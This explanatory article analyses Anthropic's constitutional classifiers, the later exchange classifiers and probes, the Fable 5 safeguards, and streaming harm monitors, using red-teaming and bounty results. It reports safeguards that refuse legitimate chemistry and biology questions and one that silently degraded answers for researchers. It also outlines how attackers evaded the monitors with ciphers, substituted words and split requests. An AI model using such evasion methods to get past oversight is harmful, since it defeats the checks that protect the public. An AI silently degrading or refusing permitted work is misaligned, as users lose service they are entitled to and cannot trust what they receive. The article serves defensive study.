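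Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person sent a query. They chose the block length so that the totals matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. People may overstate their own hours, which would make the estimate too high.

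A language model graded each answer against a list of points that typically appear in answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Participants submitted 113 reports. The researchers excluded 28, mostly because they were not applicable or attacked the wrong subject, and analysed the remaining 85.

No report answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when answers needed half as much detail as the unguarded model gave. When answers needed the same amount of detail, no report answered more than five, though the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. The hardest question had four successful reports, and the easiest had over 30.

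Even these partial successes were probably weaker than they look. Many participants replaced dangerous terms with vague ones, or obtained very long answers that happened to mention many of the points on the grader's list. When the researchers read such answers, they found general laboratory procedures without an explanation of how to apply them to the weapon in question. None of the successful reports contained well-known universal jailbreaks that keep the harmful intent explicit.

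However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any company to offer to the public. The result shows that a classifier can make a universal jailbreak very hard to find when its designers hardly worry about over-refusal. Keeping that protection at a tolerable refusal rate is harder.

The choice of target is also open to dispute. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since one that works on some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend their focus with a simple model of a weapon project as a chain of independent steps. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and 50% with a half-detailed one. Based on the most successful participant, they give an attacker a 60% chance of the first kind of answer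 and 40% of the second. The average chance per step is then

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is $(0.77/0.95)^{50}$ of what it would be with an unguarded model, or about 36,000 times smaller. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000 times in simulations. For a five-step project, however, the same formula gives a reduction of only about three times. The formula also assumes that a failed step can't be retried with a new question. Sharma and colleagues present it only as an illustration, and Willison's objection is strongest when a few answers are enough.

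### What each part contributed

To compare the parts of the system, the researchers ran a random 10% of the red-teaming queries against different configurations.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low for a model that refuses nothing. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants trying to get past the classifiers had changed the questions so much that the responses no longer answered the original ones.

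The input classifier removed 12 percentage points. The output classifier removed only another 1.5, but it could act only on attacks that had passed the first check, and it stopped three quarters of those. The comparison doesn't include an arrangement with only the output classifier, which would have shown how much the two overlap. The participants also wrote these queries while facing both classifiers, so the sample is weak evidence of what an attacker facing only one would do.

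### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then made new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and limited them to chemical weapons. They expanded the harmless list, trained on more data with more kinds of variation, and set the thresholds to keep false alarms within fixed limits. They started from a version of Haiku that had only been pretrained. Versions with safety training made worse classifiers, probably because they had already learned a broader definition of harm.

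The researchers tested the new system on a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and with them in place, no single method of disguise got answers to all ten test questions. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the red-teaming sample because the researchers had removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safeguards.

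The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. People who ask about chemistry would notice more of a difference:

- In a set of 1,000 chemistry conversations between users and chatbots, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.
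- On chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the false-alarm rate was 1.5%.
- On chemistry questions from GPQA, a test at the level of a doctorate, it was 26.05%.

Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lack expertise and that better models will reduce the problem. As of early 2025, however, working chemists were the users most likely to have a legitimate answer blocked.

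The system increased computation by 23.7%, and almost all of the increase came from reading requests. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average request, including the earlier conversation, was about 19,323 tokens long and the average answer about 607. The two classifiers were the same size, so reading the answer accounted for roughly 3% of the added computation, or 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the output classifier reads each answer once, after it is complete. Reading the answer as it streams could take a different amount of computation.

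### Why answers were easier to judge than unfamiliar requests

The test attempts included 5,681 that used disguises absent from the training data. Input classifiers did worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, although the gap was smaller for larger classifiers. Output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks.

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that only the requests were unfamiliar. A new disguise changes the wording of the request, but a model that decodes it may answer in ordinary language, and the output classifier was trained on many answers like that. This is the main reason to check the answer, and it is consistent with Claude 3.5 Haiku writing out the hidden word in the acrostic before refusing.

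The second, less encouraging explanation is that the unfamiliar disguises tended to make the protected model less capable, so its answers may have looked suspicious because they were badly written. An attack that leaves the model's abilities intact would remove that advantage. The researchers propose both explanations but did not test them separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain against better attacks.

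### How much escaped before the stop

The main tests judged complete answers, so a classifier that flagged an answer only at its last token would still have got full credit.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on the 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which the system had blocked 96.70%. They took the answers that the output classifier had stopped after the input classifier let the request through, and cut each one at the first token whose score passed the threshold. This left the text a user would have seen. A language model then compared this text with an unguarded model's answer to the same question and decided whether the text was already harmful.

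It judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful, which gives the published figure:

$$\frac{117}{10{,}000} = 1.17\%.$$

The denominator is all the attempts, including those the input classifier blocked before the model wrote anything, so the figure does not measure how often the output classifier stops an answer too late. That rate would be 117 divided by the number of answers the output classifier stopped, which the paper does not report. It would be 2.3% if the classifier stopped 5,000 answers and 11.7% if it stopped 1,000.

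The system as a whole failed to block 330 attempts (3.3%) and stopped another 117 late. Counting the late stops raises the share of attempts that may have given the attacker something useful to about 4.5%, or 447 attempts.

The test doesn't measure how many harmful tokens came before the stop. An answer could contain a few harmful sentences and still pass if the grader thought they gave away too little. If many of these answers looked odd from the first line, as the second explanation above suggests, they would also have been easier to stop early than well-written ones. The experiment was still useful because it cut each answer off where the user would have stopped seeing it, which most tests of defences that act during writing don't do.

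### When the software ignores the flag

Cutting an answer at the flagged token works only if the service stops there. During red teaming of the prototype, the fault sometimes let participants receive up to 128 more tokens. That is roughly 90 English words, or a fifth of an average Claude.ai answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku listed the ingredients in only nine words.

A larger fault was reported in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological-weapons classifiers on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. The classifiers were off from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The same setting stopped the system from logging flagged traffic, so nothing alerted Anthropic to the gap.

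Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming, according to Constantin. That is reassuringly few, but a search of what people typed could miss well-disguised requests for the same reason a check on the prompt can.

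Better classifiers would not have prevented either fault, so someone has to test the whole service, including what reaches the user's screen after a flag and whether the classifiers are running.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Participants faced eight questions, and an automatic grader told them whether they had passed each one. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 people who passed at least the first, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

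Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak. Another came close to one, but had to feed parts of the last answer to the model and make substantial changes for some other questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The original announcement shows that the universal jailbreak came from this demonstration, although Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* attributes it to a "bug bounty program".

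The total effort was similar to that spent on the prototype, but this time somebody succeeded. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because participants in the demonstration got quick feedback from the grader, which a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week to give people a fixed target. In normal use, Anthropic could have watched for accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and retrained the classifiers against the attacks those accounts found. Still, the demonstration's result is a better guide than the prototype's to what a determined group can do, since the prototype resisted attacks partly by refusing so many requests.

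The most successful methods included ciphers that hid the answer from the output classifier and harmless words substituted for dangerous ones. Both exploit the fact that the output classifier reads the answer without the request. If the prompt tells the model to call a nerve agent "water", the answer may look like advice about water. The input classifier is supposed to catch that instruction, but if it fails, the output classifier cannot determine what "water" stands for.

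Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the use of Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, at first targeting only biological weapons. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions. Slower monitors, which can't interrupt an answer, examined traffic afterwards for jailbreaks that the classifiers had missed. By then, further testing had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it found remedies.

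Anthropic no longer relies mainly on outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), by October 2026 Anthropic had an automated method that found jailbreaks in its biological-weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. By then it had also redesigned the classifiers to read each answer together with the request.

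## Constitutional Classifiers++: reading the answer together with the request

The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system did not receive the request, so it could not decode an answer written in a code that the request had defined. Such an answer may read entirely like gardening advice.

A more capable classifier would not solve this. If $y$ is the answer and $x$ the request, the best possible score for a classifier that reads only $y$ is an average over all the requests that could have produced it:

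$$P(\text{harm} \mid y) = \sum_x P(\text{harm} \mid x, y)\, P(x \mid y).$$

If 999 out of 1,000 answers with this wording are about gardening, the score should be 0.001, which is far too low to stop the answer. A classifier that also reads the request can estimate $P(\text{harm} \mid x, y)$, which may be close to 1.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a redesign, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, that addresses two weaknesses of the earlier system. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless and have the model put them together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody could interpret it without seeing the request.

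These disguises make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the doctorate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. Under two attacks that combined both methods, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. The questions have four options, so the lower figure is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that harm the model's abilities less. Neither attack used a code that depends on the request, so the figures don't show how much such a code would reduce accuracy.

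### Exchange classifiers

An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request. It first checks the request alone. Once the model starts to answer, the classifier checks the growing text in batches of tokens, reusing its stored computations for the earlier text.

Reading the answer together with the request also helps when an attacker has split up the request. The model often has to reassemble the pieces in its answer, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input classifiers to block. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave the existing input classifier the answer as well as the request, and it worked without special training.

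Constitutional Classifiers++ compares two designs. The older one checked requests with a classifier made from Claude 3.5 Haiku and answers with a smaller model, while the new one used the Haiku classifier to check the whole exchange. Both were set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Participants in a bounty programme then tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

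Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 produced answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also produced answers to all eight, but took 100 hours. The systems protected different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues think this made little difference, because the 2025 study found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

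The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the older pair, because a larger model now read the answers.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

To reduce computation, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a two-stage cascade like the one Anthropic had tested for its prompt monitors. The second classifier needs more computation than the first and checks only what the first one flags. The first classifier never refuses anything, so its false alarms add computation but don't interrupt an answer. Its threshold for flagging can therefore be low.

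In the two-stage version, the first classifier costs about a third as much as the second, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5. About 10% of traffic reaches the second stage. With the cost of the second classifier as the unit, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43,$$

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it.

The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from the newer model and better software, with which the second classifier alone used three times less computation. The cascade reduced computation by roughly another factor of two.

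OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, but its fast first classifier checks only whether the subject is biology, while Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreaks.

### A probe that allows for a harmless opening

Because the first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on the guarded model. The probe reads every layer at once but still needs very little computation. In their example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe also takes the request into account automatically, because the hidden state at each token of the answer depends on the whole conversation.

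The 2025 output classifier gave raised scores to some harmless openings, because it learned from labels for whole answers but had to score every token. Two changes to the probe's training avoid this.

The first is smoothing. If $z_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$, training uses the average over the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

A positive score means harm is more likely than not. Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and one alarming word scores 20. The average is −2.5, so the word alone does not trigger an alarm. But averaging also delays detection. If the raw score jumps from −4 to 4 when harm begins, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. When the system is running, it uses a moving average that needs only one stored number, which causes a similar delay.

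The other change concerns the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Instead of counting every position equally, it gives position $t$ the weight

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. The loss is then

$$L = \sum_t \alpha_t \Big[-\ell \log \sigma(\bar z_t) - (1-\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar z_t)\big)\Big],$$

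where $\ell$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Here are two invented exchanges with four positions each and $\tau = 1$, the value used in the study:

| Exchange | Smoothed scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless opening, then harm | −4, −4, 2, 4 | 2.05 | 0.03 |
| Harmless throughout, with one false alarm | −4, −4, −4, 2 | 0.55 | 2.11 |

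Equal weights penalise the probe heavily for correctly giving the harmless opening a low score. With the new weights, the opening hardly counts, while the false alarm adds almost four times as much to the loss as before. This suits a service that must stop at the first alarm. The probe cannot lower its loss by scoring everything as harmless, because the weights always add up to 1. If all four scores in the harmful exchange were −4, the loss would be 4.02.

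The drawback is that the new loss barely penalises the probe for recognising harm late. A harmful exchange with scores of −4, −4, −4 and 4 has a loss of 0.022, and one with −4, 4, 4 and 4 has a loss of 0.019. If harm began at the second position in both, the probe would recognise it two positions late in the first exchange, but the loss would be only 0.003 higher. The 2025 loss penalised late recognition much more.

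Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose attacks were not used in training. At a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. It did worse without smoothing and weighting, or with fewer layers.

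These tests counted an attack as stopped if the classifier fired at any point in the answer, even at the last token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the attack success rate look too low. It also means the tests don't measure how much harmful text a user would have received.

### Combining the probe and the classifier

The final system runs the probe on every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

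$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In this invented example, the system sends an exchange to the classifier if the probe's score is above −1, and stops the answer if the combined score is above 1.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking question | −4 | Not run | None | Continues |
| Student's question about poisons | 1.5 | −3 | −0.53 | Continues |
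| Disguised harmful request | 0.5 | 3 | 1.63 | Stops |
| Disguise that misleads the probe | −2 | Not run | None | Continues |

The probe alone would have stopped the student's answer and let the disguised request through. The classifier corrects both mistakes. If the classifier had given the exchange in the last row a score of 5, the combined score would have been 1.15, enough to stop the answer, but the exchange never reached the classifier. The first threshold has to be low so that exchanges like this one are passed on.

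On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% (500 in a million) for refusal. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute per query is about 0.055 of what the second classifier uses, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

Combining the probe and the classifier also improved detection, because they tended to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers agreed more closely, so combining them helped less. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested it on, which inflates the results. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the classifier, so the choice of weights can't explain much of the gain.

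In its summary for general readers, Anthropic argues that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output. Attackers who can read a model's internal states have fooled other probes, but outsiders can't read Claude's. People also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final working system, which is a more direct test than Anthropic's earlier prompt monitors faced.

### Why ordinary answer tokens were enough

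This probe's success seems to conflict with Any-Depth Alignment, which relies on an inserted assistant header because Zhang and colleagues had found that harm was hard to detect at the last written token.

However, they tested a much simpler probe. It read one layer at one token and was trained with ordinary logistic regression, which gave every sampled position equal weight. Anthropic's probe reads all layers, averages its scores over many tokens, and learns mainly from the positions where the evidence of harm is strongest. Averaging over tokens can recover some of the evidence that a header gathers in one place. Performance dropped when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues removed layers, averaging or weighting, which supports this explanation.

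The tasks also differed. Zhang and colleagues wanted a correct verdict at every depth they sampled, across many kinds of harm. Anthropic's probe was meant to detect a narrow range of weapons-related content and needed to flag it only once during an answer. Neither study compared headers with ordinary tokens using the same model, data and training method, so a header might still improve Anthropic's probe.

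### Cost, robustness and refusals

The table compares the four systems. Computation is relative to the older design with separate classifiers.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
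| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system it described in 2025.

The final system refused 500 queries per million, slightly more than the 380 and 360 refused by the two middle systems. The probe may be part of the reason, since it flagged more harmless scientific requests in the earlier test. The systems also ran at different times, so changes in what users asked could explain some of the difference.

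The system flagged 0.05% of all queries, some of which may really have been harmful. Anthropic's summary describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, but that comparison uses the 0.38% increase in refusals reported in 2025, which was not statistically significant. The drop is 32% compared with the older design that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt for their own tests.

### What 21 vulnerabilities can show

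The vulnerability rates depend on very few events. If participants find vulnerabilities independently and at a steady rate, the number they find follows a Poisson distribution,

$$P(n) = \frac{\mu^n e^{-\mu}}{n!},$$

where $\mu$ is the average number they would find if they could repeat the test many times. A 95% interval contains the values of $\mu$ that fit the observed count reasonably well. For the final system, with one finding, the upper limit is the $\mu$ at which one or none would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

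$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu) = 0.025, \qquad \mu \approx 5.6.$$

Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 28 per million.

| System | Findings | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

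All four intervals overlap, so the counts do not establish that the final system is the most robust. If the final system were just as easy to break as the oldest one, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time.

The evidence for reading the whole exchange is somewhat better. The three later systems together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million, compared with 18.7 for separate classifiers. Chance alone would produce such a low share of the findings about 4% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because attackers learn from their own successes, so findings aren't independent, and because Anthropic raised the maximum reward and replaced four of the eight questions before it tested the last two systems.

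A bounty programme can also miss attacks that more capable people would find. No participant got full answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that no participant found a jailbreak for the final system that answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. That is encouraging, but as with the two-stage version, the result depends on who is attacking.

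### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that cover weapons, offensive cybersecurity work, most questions about biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Another classifier covers the development of frontier language models.

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in under 5% of sessions. Programmers who use the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

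According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards use a probe on the model's hidden states to screen all traffic. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the two together decide whether to block them. Anthropic modelled this on the constitutional classifiers. The general arrangement is the same as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but Fable 5 may use different weights, thresholds or training.

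These safeguards can recognise harm quite late. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The early turns may have been harmless preparation. Anthropic says the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's cyber tests that included no attempts to evade them.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to treat partial output as incomplete and discard it when the classifiers interrupt an answer that has already begun to reach the user. An ordinary developer's software can do this, but an attacker has no reason to discard the text.

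Deliberate attacks had mixed results. Anthropic built an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get the model to complete a short cyber task, and could go back or start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, both with their normal safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks in a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps when it worked as an agent, but they could not reliably complete long tasks.

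### False alarms and the safety margin

Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. With the margin in place, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless material. The margin on Fable 5 was much larger than on any earlier model.

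It was particularly large in biology, where Anthropic initially blocked almost every question. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) showed that basic questions about cancer went to the weaker model. Anthropic told the outlet that it had needed to be "overly conservative" to release Fable 5 safely.

Programmers had similar trouble. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards, scored 88%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interruptions as a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, whose company directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that the interruptions were part of the reason its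 users wanted to rely less on Claude.

Checking more context can also cause new false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. If the user switches back to Fable 5, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback.

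The figure of under 5% of sessions is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because a session can contain many queries. If every session had 50 queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 2.5% of sessions would contain a flag. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more subjects and have a wider margin, both of which increase false alarms however accurate the classifiers are.

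On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after the US government imposed export controls on the model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

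In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. Its researchers rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). These changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should notice the difference, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable Opus 5, so Anthropic did not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology.

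Anthropic reports that a later version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### From hidden to visible safeguards

Users could see when Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology safeguards switched models. But when the original safeguard for frontier language-model development detected such work, it reduced the model's abilities without notifying the user. A researcher could therefore have received a worse answer and thought it was the best Fable 5 could do.

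AI researchers objected strongly, and within two days of the launch Anthropic announced these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology and its reasons for the original choice. Users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to withstand more attempts to bypass it. Anthropic had thought a hidden safeguard could target a narrower set of requests, cause very few false alarms and be ready sooner.

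Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, also objected to the restriction itself. He argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it (Fortune, 2026).

In a post reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, warned that making the safeguards visible would make them easier to work around. Keeping them robust would therefore mean more false alarms for other users until the classifiers improved.

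## Streaming monitors: how early harm can be detected

Outside researchers can't run Anthropic's classifiers, so they can't measure how much harmful text reaches users before the classifiers fire. Several groups have built their own monitors for unfinished answers and published how early the monitors fire. In these tests, the monitors stop most harmful answers within a few sentences, but the results depend on what each monitor was trained to predict and where the testers marked the start of the harm.

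### Guard models trained on complete answers

Llama Guard and similar guard models are language models trained to judge whether a finished answer is harmful, usually by reading it together with the request. A service can run one on an unfinished answer by treating the text so far as complete and repeating the check as the text grows.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on complete answers, then ran them after every token to measure the effect on accuracy. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a classifier misses few cases and raises few false alarms, and averaged it over harmful and harmless answers. For a classifier with 7 billion parameters, this average fell from 92.8% on complete answers to 78.6% on fragments. The classifier still caught 98.4% of the harmful answers, but it also stopped 36.8% of the harmless ones, even though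 it needed ten high harm scores before it could stop an answer.

Checking after each sentence gives a guard fewer chances to be wrong and more complete text to read. *SentGuard* compares several guards this way on WildGuardTest, a standard test set:

| Guard | Harmful answers caught after one sentence | Caught within six sentences | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.9% | 69.7% | 14.8% |
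| Llama Guard 4 | 36.6% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted as a guard | 23.4% | 72.6% | 16.3% |
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 94.4% | 4.5% |

Llama Guard 4 raised fairly few false alarms but was often late. GPT-5.5 was also late, and it stopped one harmless answer in six. SentGuard was trained on partial answers, with extra examples around the first unsafe sentence. However, the timing counts start at the beginning of the answer, so a guard that correctly lets a harmless first sentence pass scores lower than one that flags the answer too soon.

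Repeated checks also take a lot of computation. Qwen (2025), the team that develops the Qwen models, simulated a guard that rereads the whole answer after every 32 new tokens. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, that guard reads

$$32 + 64 + \dots + 1024 = 16{,}896$$

tokens, or 16.5 times the length of the answer. A monitor that keeps its earlier computations reads each token once.

### Learning from labelled words

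Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor to judge partial text from the start. It needed training data that showed which parts of an answer were harmful, so they created a collection of about 29,000 prompt-answer pairs:

1. They took answers from an existing safety collection and added harmful ones written by a model without refusal training.
2. A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled every sentence harmful or harmless.
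3. The researchers kept a harmful answer only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless answer only if it had none.
4. In each harmful sentence, software labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. All other words counted as harmless.

The last step is crude because it labels even ordinary nouns as harmful when they appear in a harmful sentence. Li and colleagues also tried labelling words by asking GPT-4o-mini to make an answer harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and by comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one. Monitors trained on those labels did worse.

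During training, the monitor has two scorers. One scores each token, and the other judges the whole answer from the hidden state at its last token. A third part of the loss links them. If $c$ is the whole-answer score and $m$ is the highest token score, it is

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c + c\,m).$$

If the whole-answer scorer gives $c=0.9$, the loss is 1.27 when the highest token score, $m$, is 0.2, but only 0.09 when $m$ is 0.9. The term therefore trains the monitor to find at least one harmful token in every harmful answer. It barely penalises high token scores in answers scored as harmless, since the loss is only 0.01 when $c=0.1$ and $m=0.9$. The monitor therefore has to learn from the token labels not to flag harmless answers. When Li and colleagues removed the term, the share of harmful answers their monitors caught fell by about 5 to 6 percentage points.

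After training, the researchers discard the whole-answer scorer. The monitor scores each token as the model writes it and stops the answer once four tokens have scored above a threshold. The four need not be consecutive, so a long harmless answer has more chances to reach four and be stopped by mistake. Raising the required number from one to ten increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%.

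### What the 18% average hides

The monitor reached an F1 score above 95% after reading, on average, the first 18% of an answer. Its largest version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones.

The harmful answers in the collection average about 416 words, and 18% of that is 75 words. The average combines very early stops with quite late ones. About half of the harmful answers stopped within the first 10% of their length and just over 80% within the first 30%. Suppose the first half stopped at 5% on average and the next 30% of answers at 20%. For the overall average to be 18%, the slowest fifth would have to stop at an average of

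$$\frac{18 - 0.5 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 20}{0.2} = 47.5\%,$$

or nearly 200 words into a typical answer.

The percentage of an answer written before a monitor stops it doesn't show how quickly the monitor recognised the harm, because harm can begin at any point. A stop at 18% is late if the first sentence is harmful, but if the answer turns harmful only halfway through, after a long harmless introduction, the same stop comes before there is anything to detect. Li and colleagues found harmful words spread roughly evenly through the answers they studied, so many of those answers probably turned harmful early. An attack that delays the harmful part could produce very different figures.

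The false-alarm rate may be higher in use than in this test. Li and colleagues started with 29,564 harmless answers and ended with 16,245. The only filter they describe removes harmless answers in which the language model had labelled a sentence as harmful, and the model had been instructed to give sensitive sentences that label too. The test set therefore contains none of the harmless answers most likely to set off a monitor.

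### A verdict for every token

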